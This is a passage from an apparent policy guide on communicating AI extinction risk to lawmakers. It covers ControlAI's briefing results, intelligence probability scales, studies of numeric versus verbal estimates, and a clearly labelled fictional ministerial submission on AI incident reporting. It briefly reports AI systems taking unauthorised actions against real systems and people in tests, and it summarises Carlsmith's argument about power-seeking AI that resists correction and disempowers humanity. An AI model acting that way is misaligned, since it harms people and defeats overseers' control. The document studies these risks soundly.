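The numbers have grown since. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan to approach lawmakers directly, gave new British totals in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), and Andrea Miotti (2026) published international totals a month later. ControlAI also keeps a page on its American work.

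| Date | Briefings | Results ControlAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 UK lawmakers | One in three supported the campaign |
| February 2026 | Over 150 UK lawmakers | 112 UK supporters and two debates in the House of Lords |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in several countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | A supporter's proposed amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill |
| June 2026 | Over 100 members of the US Congress and staff | Over 195,000 messages from citizens to elected officials |

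The American row doesn't separate members of Congress from staff and gives no number of supporters, so it can't show whether the British results have carried over. The request is also much bigger in the United States, where ControlAI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

### What the signatures show

Alfour thinks these results settle the matter. In his view, lawmakers naturally care about staying alive, so persuading them is "literally the easiest step". He says the hard parts are getting their attention, telling them about the danger and finding something they can do about it. He accuses much of the AI safety community of spending a decade coming up with clever reasons to avoid the subject.

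The signatures disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign such a statement. But they don't show that plain speaking works better than a softer approach, because nobody gave similar lawmakers a softer briefing and compared the results.

Even the briefings' success rate is uncertain. If all 112 supporters had signed after one of the roughly 150 briefings, the rate would be about three in four, but Miotti puts it at about one in two. Several dozen supporters may have signed without a briefing, which would explain the difference but also mean that the briefings didn't produce all the support.

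A reader of Alfour's post counted only 35 MPs among the supporters, about 5% of the 650 in the House of Commons. The reader then searched online for what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the others, the reader found either nothing or remarks on subjects like deepfakes and data centres. A separate motion critical of AI had recently attracted 33 MPs, which suggests that collecting about 35 names isn't very hard. But five MPs are a tiny sample, and a web search would miss anything they did in private. The head of a French group that does similar work called the total impressive.

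ControlAI emailed every lawmaker in Britain, and those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing were probably more curious or more worried than those who ignored the email. García Martínez knows that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting stupid, so she counts what they do afterwards. A signature is better evidence than a compliment, but it doesn't commit a lawmaker to vote for a law. Another reader made this point to Alfour, saying that lawmakers may need only attention and information to sign a vague statement, but need real persuasion to pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public steps, each harder than the last.

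The two debates and the proposed amendment are steps of that kind, but small ones. The House of Lords debates many subjects, and a member can propose an amendment that has no chance of passing.

A randomised trial like the one with Brazilian mayors would be a better test. ControlAI can't run one in Britain because it has already written to every lawmaker there. In a new country, it could write to a random half of the lawmakers first. It could also open half its briefings with extinction and half with cyberattacks, then check a year later which lawmakers had spoken in debates or proposed amendments.

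ControlAI might refuse to run the second version. Alfour says that people who believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. García Martínez likewise tells advocates that concealing it helps nobody. This argument doesn't depend on how many lawmakers sign.

Requiring advocates to state every concern would be too strict, because every brief leaves things out. A specialist who asks for better tests of AI hacking skills needn't mention extinction if the tests are worth having anyway. An official has more reason to feel misled if the advocate supports the request only because of the fear of extinction, since the arguments the official is weighing didn't convince the advocate.

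ControlAI has faced this charge itself, over a past campaign against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented under Alfour's post that the campaign had exaggerated the harm, and he guessed that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. ControlAI now refuses to support policies that don't address extinction, including bans on new data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes nearly the opposite view and treats local opponents of data centres as useful allies, whatever their reasons.

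### What advocates could cite by 2026

The 2023 statement was becoming less effective as an opening. In February 2026, Alfour called it old and complained that its signatories had been less explicit since. Within a few months, advocates had newer statements to cite. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January that AI could create extreme inequality. Later in the year, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and safety research could keep up.

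Anthropic's argument is more useful to an official than the statement, because it is about a pause that governments could prepare for. They could ask what a pause would involve, how anyone would check it and which laws would need to change. But Anthropic isn't promising to stop, and an advocate who cites the argument in support of a permanent ban would be overstating it. Amodei's warning about inequality is just as useful to someone who wants to start with a familiar risk.

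Some lawmakers no longer needed an advocate to raise catastrophic risk from AI. At a US House subcommittee discussion in April 2026, members asked about government data in chatbots and about pornographic fakes. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Many members were also worried by Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities.

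That announcement gave members a recent event to ask about, unlike a general warning about superintelligence. The discussion also moved between familiar risks and the end of humanity, and nobody had to choose between them. But an advocate who speaks plainly at such a meeting should expect direct replies. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

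## What officials do with numbers and with words such as "likely"

An official writing up that exchange would probably describe the chance of the world ending with a word like "unlikely" instead of a percentage, and each reader would decide how unlikely that was. Intelligence services have argued about such words since the early 1950s. Several now have a probability lexicon, an official table that ties each word to a range of percentages.

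### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed to this wording. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their figures ran from about 20% to 80%.

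A similar phrase may have done damage ten years later. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the heads of the US armed forces privately gave a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro about a 30% chance of success. But they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected people to read "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant good odds and approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion.

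Kent wanted analysts to share a short list of terms with agreed odds. His first draft had 11 terms, but he cut the list to five because he decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. The ranges left gaps. Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15%, for example, would have fallen between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

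Kent also said that when nobody could estimate an event's odds, analysts should call it "possible", with no modifier such as "serious" or "distinct". He hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans, as long as analysts didn't overuse the word on trivial matters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody has good enough evidence to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, could call that outcome "possible" in Kent's sense. A minister would then know that the danger was worth planning for, but not how much to spend on it.

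Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought that writers could convey only a general sense of such judgments. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and won't notice when a writer has chosen a word precisely. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. According to Heard's book review, *War and Chance*, Kent had campaigned for a common lexicon for 14 years without success by the time he published the essay. The introduction to a later copy of the essay says that his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

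### The American and British scales

Something close to Kent's table did become official policy in the end. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets rules for all the American intelligence agencies, put one in its directive ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). When analysts state how likely something is, they have to use one of these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
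|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts also have to distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how sound they think the basis for a judgment is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows almost nothing about a country might also give a coup there a 50% chance, but with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

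Separating likelihood from confidence would be useful for AI risk. An analyst could write that a takeover by AI systems is very unlikely, and then, in a second sentence, that confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one person's estimates for six steps. Under the directive, analysts should also state the assumptions a judgment depends on and what new evidence would change it. Muehlhauser asks for much the same in his guide to reasoning transparency, so an advocate who follows his advice has already done much of what an American analyst needs.

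Three days after the directive took effect, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in a memo that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products" to express likelihood (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). The agency's guide had 34 terms for analysts to remember. An analyst who thought something had a 30% chance of happening had to choose a word for it and hope the reader would infer roughly the same figure.

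British analysts use a probability yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) describes in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The yardstick also has seven ranges, but with gaps between them. "Remote chance" covers anything up to about 5% and "highly unlikely" covers about 10% to 20%, so an analyst with an estimate of 7% has to round it down or up.

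On the British yardstick, a "realistic possibility" means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%, though it sounds like a cautious way to say that something could happen. An advocate who tells a British analyst that extinction is a realistic possibility has therefore made a very strong claim, perhaps by accident. Other readers could interpret the phrase in widely different ways. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on a quiz that asked people what percentage they attached to various phrases, and the answers varied most for this one.

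Analysts don't always follow these scales. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, thinks they seldom consult the American one, partly because they do much of their best work in quick emails or phone calls. The writer had also sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader only needed to know that it was likely. In 2017, American agencies published a report on Russian interference in the 2016 election that included a lexicon. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that the report's main judgments used none of the lexicon's terms. The agencies said only that they had "high" or "moderate" confidence.

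### AI estimates on the American scale

Some of the estimates from earlier sections would look like this to a reader of American intelligence reports:

| Estimate | Probability | American term |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | None |
| Median AI expert, extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Almost no chance |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 5.1% | Very unlikely |
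| Lina Khan's p(doom) | 15% | Very unlikely |
| Soares's figures for the same six premises | 69% | Likely |

The scale shows that Soares disagrees with the others, but it hides large differences between low estimates. Estimates of 6% and 19% are both "very unlikely", although the second means more than three times as many expected deaths. Carlsmith's 5.1% gets the same term as Khan's 15%, but 4.9% would have been "almost no chance". The superforecasters' estimate and the sceptics' 0.12% from the follow-up study are both below the bottom of the scale, so an analyst using its terms could not show that one is three times the other.

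These differences can decide whether a policy is worth its cost. Take the imaginary $10 billion safety rule from the section on probabilities, which would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance is 3%, the rule prevents an expected loss of $150 billion:

0.03 × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $150 billion

That is 15 times what the rule costs. But a minister who reads that there is "almost no chance" of the disaster could easily reject the rule without asking for the figure.

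The American scale is for analysts who mostly write about what foreign governments are doing or will do next. They may rarely need to tell 0.1% from 1%, but people who plan for disasters do. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country, gives the likelihood of rare disasters in numerical bands. An advocate in Britain who wants to put a percentage in a brief can point out that the government already does this for other dangers.

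### How readers understand the words

A lexicon only works if readers know it or happen to use words the same way. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities. They first looked at how ordinary people in Britain and Australia read sentences from the UN's climate panel, whose lexicon defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Participants could look at the definitions while they read, but only about a quarter of their best estimates fell inside the official ranges. Most people read the extreme terms as less extreme than the panel intended.

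They then asked small groups of Canadian and British intelligence analysts which percentages best fitted each term. The table compares the average answers with the American ranges.

| Term | Official range | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 23% | 17% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31% | 28% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% | 74% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 83% | 83% |
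| Almost certainly | 95–99% | 84% | 89% |

The middle terms worked well. "Remote chance" did not, and the Canadians even gave it a higher average than "very unlikely". Analysts disagreed widely about it, and since nobody can answer below zero, a few high answers pull the average up. Still, it is a poor phrase for a 3% chance of extinction if some professionals think it means 20%. In the 1960s, a survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* had already found that people agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other expressions.

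At the time, the American and British lexicons gave different ranges for every term. "Unlikely" meant 20% to 45% in the American lexicon and 15% to 20% in the British one. The current British range is about 25% to 35%, so the two are closer now, but an advocate who sends the same paper to both governments should still not rely on the word alone.

Ho and colleagues recommend using words and numbers together, as in "very unlikely (about 6%)". Readers who prefer words get one, and the number makes its meaning clear. A writer who is less sure can give a wider range in the brackets.

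### Do numbers make readers too confident?

The usual objection to this advice is that a percentage looks scientific. A minister who reads "65%" may think that somebody has calculated it, and take a risk that they would have avoided if they had read "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in experiments with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at about the rank of colonel. The researchers registered their plans before they started, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

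They asked officials to imagine decisions such as whether to rescue three American aid workers held by the Islamic State. At random, officials got the risks either in words or in numbers. The main version of the rescue mission went like this:

| What could happen | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected compound | Likely | 65% |
| If so, special forces get them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
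| American soldiers die or suffer wounds | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid harms civilians nearby | Unlikely | 35% |

Officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create false confidence, officials who saw numbers should have been more eager to act.

Numbers didn't make officials more willing to support action. In one group of 199 officials, who judged only the raid, average support for it fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 people recruited online, who also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points. But in the largest group of officials, 208 people who judged all three cases, the drop was only 0.10 points and could easily have been chance. The results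 are good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officials careful.

Part of the extra caution may come from the way the researchers matched words to numbers. The intelligence analysts in the table above put "likely" at 69% to 74%, and "very likely" at 83%. Someone who reads the words that way will think the raid has a better chance of success than someone who sees the numbers:

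In numbers: 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%
In words, as the Canadians read them: 0.69 × 0.83 = 57%
In words, as the British read them: 0.74 × 0.83 = 61%

If the officials given words read them as the analysts did, they would also have thought the raid less likely to harm civilians, because the analysts put "unlikely" at about 30% and the officials given numbers saw 35%. The officials given numbers would then have been judging a slightly worse mission, which could explain why they liked it less. The experiment can't separate this from a general effect of numbers. Either way, it doesn't support the fear that a percentage would push a minister into rash action.

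### What numbers do to the writer

Officials had more trouble when they had to produce the numbers themselves. In their second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked officials to judge how likely statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half gave a percentage and the rest chose one of seven terms. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers replaced each answer with the average percentage for the matching term, then calculated Brier scores, the squared errors explained earlier. The officials who used numbers did 14% worse.

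People who gave numbers did worse mainly because their answers were more extreme, on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for people who used words. Someone who feels nearly sure may write 95%, but may choose "very likely" from a list of words, and "very likely" also covers lower probabilities.

Other ways of translating the words into numbers put the gap at between 6% and 11%. Most of the gap came from the weakest participants. Without the worst quarter, it fell to 5%, and among the better half there was no clear difference. A department that wants numbers from its staff should therefore start by training those who are bad at estimating.

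Friedman later ran a much bigger study of how well officials judge uncertainty, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). It used 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, who came from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

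Some officials answered with official terms instead of percentages, and they were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. So a minister who bans percentages will still get overconfident advice, and will find it harder to check.

Officials also found it easier to believe a claim than to doubt it. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but over 280 pairs of questions like this, they added up to 110%. Friedman therefore advises analysts to spread their probabilities over several explanations instead of judging one on its own. An official who asks an advocate how likely it is that AI will escape human control should also ask how likely it is that it won't, and check that the answers add up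 to 100%.

About two minutes of training improved officials' scores. Some officials, chosen at random, read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for everyone else (lower is better). The trained officials still did worse than someone who always says 50%. Almost all of the gain came from greater caution, and nobody knows how long it lasted, because the officials took only one survey.

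The survey collected quick answers, while officials who write a real assessment have more time and colleagues who check it. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were not confident enough. Friedman's results are therefore a better guide to what an official thinks in a meeting than to what a department says after weeks of work.

### What a minister loses when analysts round to words

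Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether exact percentages are more useful than words, given how badly people estimate. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from American intelligence. Volunteers gave percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the range for the matching term and measured how much worse the scores became.

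Take the forecasts of 6% and 19% again. Both are "very unlikely", so both become 12.5%. If 6% was right, the expected Brier score rises from 0.0564 to 0.0606:

0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564
0.0564 + (0.125 − 0.06)² = 0.0606

The forecast is now about 7% less accurate. The same calculation gives a loss of about 3% for the 19% forecast. But the original percentages might have been wrong, in which case rounding might do no harm or even help.

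The table shows the average loss of accuracy in the tournament. Two of the scales are coarser than the American one. The first has only low, medium and high, and the second shows only whether something is more likely than not.

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven American terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels | 31.4% | 562% |

Using the seven terms made ordinary forecasters only slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lost more accuracy because their percentages contained more information, though the huge figures for their losses partly reflect how small their errors already were. On a typical question, the seven terms made superforecasters only 1.7% less accurate. The three-level scale reduced both groups' accuracy much more, which is a good reason not to describe AI risk as "low", "medium" or "high".

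People with more education or better mathematical skills were no better at making fine distinctions between probabilities, once the researchers took their general accuracy into account, so these results don't excuse Kent's "poets" from giving numbers. An hour of training helped people do this, and so did working in a team.

The results for low probabilities matter most here, because many estimates of extinction risk are low. The researchers also tried a scale with seven equal ranges, on which everything up to 14% becomes 7%. This made the superforecasters' low estimates 86% less accurate on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss was 3.4%, but on a typical question their low estimates became very slightly more accurate. Many people who say 2% apparently can't tell a 2% chance from a 7% chance. Nobody can yet tell whether AI experts resemble the superforecasters or the wider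 group when they estimate extinction risk, so we don't know how much accuracy a minister would lose if an official replaced an expert's 3% with a word.

These losses also understate the stakes because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, Brier scores barely change when forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events. When a correct forecast of 6% becomes 12.5%, the expected number of deaths roughly doubles, but the score worsens by only 0.004.

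### From ordinary forecasts to extinction

The research on how people understand words probably carries over best, because "remote chance" is ambiguous whether it describes a coup or the end of humanity. But Ho and colleagues suggest that people may read "unlikely" differently for the side effects of a painkiller than for those of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease, and extinction is a more extreme case than either.

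The experiment on decisions is less informative. In the main rescue mission, the lowest probability was 35%, and officials knew roughly what a raid involves. The experiment doesn't show how a minister would respond to a 3% chance of something that has never happened. Numbers might make the minister more careful in that case too, or the minister might dismiss 3% as too small to bother with.

The research on accuracy is the least applicable to extinction risk from AI. On average, people in the tournament made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman, Baker and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether precise numbers are useful for forecasts several years ahead. Forecasters could also learn from their mistakes by seeing how earlier questions had turned out, which nobody can do with extinction.

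Correcting estimates of AI risk with the officials' survey results would be a mistake. Friedman advises people who think something is unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than 10%. That is sensible for surveys in which the statements are often true. But it would turn the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction into roughly even odds, only because officials had been wrong about subjects such as defence spending. People also tend to believe whatever claim they are asked about, which would suggest that 3% is too high. Neither correction is justified without evidence about questions of this kind.

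Readers may take little notice of a range around an estimate. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers tend to neglect confidence intervals when they change their minds in response to research. The Brazilian mayors made a related mistake when they gave too little extra weight to much larger studies. If a brief says "5% (range 1% to 40%)", an official may well remember only the 5%. The writer could add that a careful person could arrive at 1% or 40% from the same argument, and that the minister should choose a policy that makes sense at both.

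## Turning a long argument into a two-page submission: a worked example

Suppose an AI safety group sends Carlsmith's six premises to a British technology minister, and an official has to turn them into a submission. The published sources are real, but the case is fictional, including the minister, the Technology Bill, the dates, the costs, the £100 billion disaster and the estimate of how much a new law would reduce the risk of that disaster.

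### Finding the decision

The official can't get a recommendation by shortening Carlsmith's report, because the report doesn't contain one. Carlsmith says he doesn't address which measures might lower the risk.

New Zealand's Context, Trigger, Question method helps here. The context is that companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The trigger has a real part and an invented part. The real part is that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two AI companies published accounts of AI systems taking unauthorised action against real computer systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. The invented part is the Technology Bill, whose drafters need instructions by 10 November. The question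 is whether the Bill should require AI developers to report serious incidents.

Carlsmith thought AI systems might never do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected "a good number of warning shots" first, smaller failures that would prompt people to act. A duty to report such failures is relevant to his argument because a government can act only on the ones it hears about.

### Cutting the premises and the jargon

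The official keeps only what could change this decision.

| Carlsmith's premise | What the official does with it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful systems that plan | Shortens it: companies already sell systems that plan, though less powerful ones |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Cuts it, because the duty covers whatever companies build |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Replaces it with a smaller claim, that developers can't always prevent unauthorised actions |
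| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Replaces it with a £100 billion disaster from any kind of AI failure |
| Humanity permanently loses power | Moves it to an annex |
| This is an existential catastrophe | Moves it to an annex |

The official also has to add two claims that Carlsmith didn't make: that the government would otherwise miss some serious incidents, and that hearing about them would help it prevent harm. These are now the weakest parts of the case, and more evidence about AI takeovers wouldn't strengthen them.

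The language also has to change. Carlsmith writes about "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) that are "practically PS-misaligned" (PS stands for power-seeking). *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* has a plainer version, in which some capable systems develop goals that are "misaligned with human goals". The Policy Project tells officials to ask whether a member of the public would know a term, and they probably wouldn't know "misaligned". So the official writes that AI systems "sometimes do serious things that their developers neither asked for nor expected".

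That is easier to read but is a weaker claim. It covers a system that deletes a hospital's records by mistake, whereas Carlsmith was worried about systems that would try to stop people from correcting them. The official can use the weaker claim here only because the government would want to hear about both.

### Giving each claim a source

The claim about the gap in British law comes from Schwab and colleagues, who compared 20 jurisdictions and found that outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. They didn't cover defence or national security, and older laws apply to some cases. For example, a company that leaks personal data may have to tell the data protection regulator, whether or not AI caused the leak.

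For the July events, the official should cite the accounts the institute and the companies published, not a survey that mentions them. The minister also needs to know that no British law required the companies to publish. Opponents will say the companies' voluntary publication proves the duty is unnecessary. The best reply is that nobody outside the companies knows what they chose not to publish.

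The submission should leave out Shaffer Shane's striking figure of more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014, which appears in *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for the British think tank CLTR. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded only 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. Existing databases use different definitions, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out, and a minister couldn't tell from either total how many incidents were serious.

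There is little evidence that a reporting duty would prevent harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues from other fields' experience that reporting could be an important way to manage AI risks, but adds that nobody has yet done it widely for AI. The official therefore has to label the expected reduction in risk as an assumption.

### Four options

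HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing options, requires officials to keep "business as usual" on every shortlist. All the costs below are invented.

| Option | Cost per year | What it offers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | No new spending | Companies publish what they choose | The government misses a warning |
| 2. Voluntary reporting | £5 million | A quick start without a new law | Companies with the most to hide stay silent |
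| 3. Legal duty | £30 million | Reports from every large developer that sells in Britain | Foreign companies ignore it, or send piles of trivial reports |
| 4. Licensing | £200 million | A chance to stop a dangerous system before its release | Companies keep new systems out of Britain, or officials approve systems they can't properly test |

Doing nothing also has a cost. Each 0.1% chance of a £100 billion disaster in a given year adds £100 million to the country's expected losses for that year.

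The voluntary option would improve on what exists. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes databases that rely on public reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations. A voluntary government scheme could pay its staff, but it still wouldn't get reports from unwilling companies.

Licensing is harder for Britain than for the United States. Schwab and colleagues class Britain among the countries that must govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". That is a little too strong, since Britain could require a licence to sell a model there. But a company could respond by leaving the British market.

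The official recommends the legal duty, partly because it keeps the other options open. If the reports reveal frequent serious failures, a later minister will have better evidence for licensing. If they don't, Parliament can repeal the duty.

The details of the duty matter as much as the choice of option. Schwab and colleagues say that a reporting duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 had no stated consequence. The official copies the deadlines from the EU's code of practice so that companies can send both authorities much the same report. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies that sign the code have two days to report disruption of operations, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

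The trigger for reporting is the easiest part to get wrong. If companies had to report only deaths and major damage, they might not have to report anything like the July events. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty anywhere to report near misses, the warnings Carlsmith hoped people would learn from. The official adds near misses to the duty, which is one good reason to read the full argument before writing the submission.

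Companies may hide near misses if they expect punishment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American aviation offers limited immunity to encourage people to report safety problems. The official's version includes a fine for concealing an incident but not for reporting one.

### The break-even figure

The minister will want to know whether all this is worth £30 million a year. Officials could spend weeks arguing about p(doom) without finding out. It is easier to find the break-even chance, as with the imaginary $10 billion safety rule earlier. Suppose the duty would cut the chance of a £100 billion disaster by a tenth:

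£30 million ÷ (0.1 × £100 billion) = 0.003, or 0.3% a year

The duty is worth having if the chance of such a disaster is above that.

A £100 billion disaster would be somewhat smaller than Hurricane Katrina, which did about $160 billion of damage by a figure Carlsmith uses. An AI system could cause one without taking over, by shutting down banks or power stations for long enough. Soares and a superforecaster who disagree completely about extinction could therefore both accept that the chance of such a disaster is above 0.3%.

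Officials already have their own version of this rationalist habit. The Treasury calls the point at which an option stops being worth the money a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses an imaginary project that costs £2 million up front and would be worth funding until that cost reached £2.58 million. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* also assumes a 1.0% "probability of catastrophic risk" when it reduces the value of future benefits. That figure covers many kinds of upheaval that could wipe out a project's benefits, so it shouldn't be quoted as the Treasury's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

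American agencies do the same calculation and call it break-even analysis. In *Nonquantifiable*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) says it is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper limit on the uncertain quantity. The minister's advisers don't need a more exact figure if they agree that the chance of disaster is at least 1% a year, but they still have a disagreement to settle if some of them think it could be 0.01%.

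The quarrel can also move to the assumption that the duty cuts the risk by a tenth. These are the break-even figures for other assumptions:

| Reduction in risk | £100 billion disaster | £10 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% a year | 3% a year |
| One twentieth | 0.6% a year | 6% a year |
| One hundredth | 3% a year | 30% a year |

The Treasury tells officials to correct for optimism by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. If the duty costs 50% more than estimated and is half as effective, the break-even figure triples to 0.9%.

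A good reviewer would also compare the duty with the voluntary scheme. If £5 million of voluntary reporting achieved half the reduction, the duty would cost an extra £25 million for the other half:

£25 million ÷ (0.05 × £100 billion) = 0.5% a year

So at a 0.4% chance of disaster, the duty beats doing nothing, but the voluntary scheme is better value.

Carlsmith's figures would not have settled the matter. His first four premises give about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, that is also about 0.3% a year, but the match is a coincidence. He counts damage worldwide and leaves out AI failures unrelated to power-seeking, while the Treasury counts costs to people in Britain.

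Some benefits can't be included in the sum. Sunstein (2024) describes an American rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars. To justify it, the government pointed to harms that it hadn't priced, such as the lifelong anguish of parents who run over their own child. A minister might likewise value being able to tell Parliament what went wrong after an AI accident, and so could accept the duty even if the risk were slightly below 0.3%.

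### The first page

The first page follows the DWP template, which requires numbered paragraphs and separates what the minister should agree to from what the minister should note.

> From: Head of AI incidents
> To: Minister for Technology
> Date: 2 November 2026
>
> **Artificial intelligence: making companies report serious incidents**
>
> **Issue**
>
> 1\. You need to decide whether the Technology Bill should make companies that build the most advanced AI systems report serious incidents to us. British law does not require this. In July, two companies and the AI Security Institute revealed that AI systems had taken unauthorised action against real computer systems and people during tests. A duty to report would cost about £30 million a year (£8 million for the department and £22 million for companies).
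>
> **Recommendation**
>
> 2\. We recommend that the Bill create a legal duty to report (option 3 of 4). Companies would report incidents and serious near misses within 2 to 15 days. We would fine them for hiding an incident but not for reporting one.
>
> 3\. The duty pays for itself if the chance of a £100 billion AI disaster is above 0.3% a year. This assumes that the duty cuts the chance by a tenth, which nobody has tested. Voluntary reporting would be cheaper and might bring some of the same benefit.
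>
> 4\. Some experts fear that people will permanently lose control to AI systems, which would be far worse. Others think this very unlikely. Our recommendation does not depend on this risk. Annex A explains the argument and gives the range of estimates.
>
> **Timing**
>
> 5\. This is routine. We need your decision by 9 November because we have to send instructions to the Bill's drafters the next day.

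The two pages after this contain the options table, the sources and the legal and financial advice. Annex A has Carlsmith's six premises with his probabilities, his range of 1% to 40%, and Soares's much higher figures. The minister probably won't read the annex, so paragraph 4 has to be on the first page. Without that paragraph, the minister might approve the duty and only later learn from a journalist that the group behind the idea expects AI to end the world.

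### What the minister no longer sees

The submission leaves out several things that a careful reader of Carlsmith would know.

- **How the steps depend on each other.** The minister gets separate statements, and can't tell that rejecting one early step would lower the probability of everything after it.
- **What the steps have in common.** Carlsmith warned that people may treat his premises as less connected than they are. The break-even sum has the same weakness, because it treats the size of the danger and the usefulness of the duty as unrelated.
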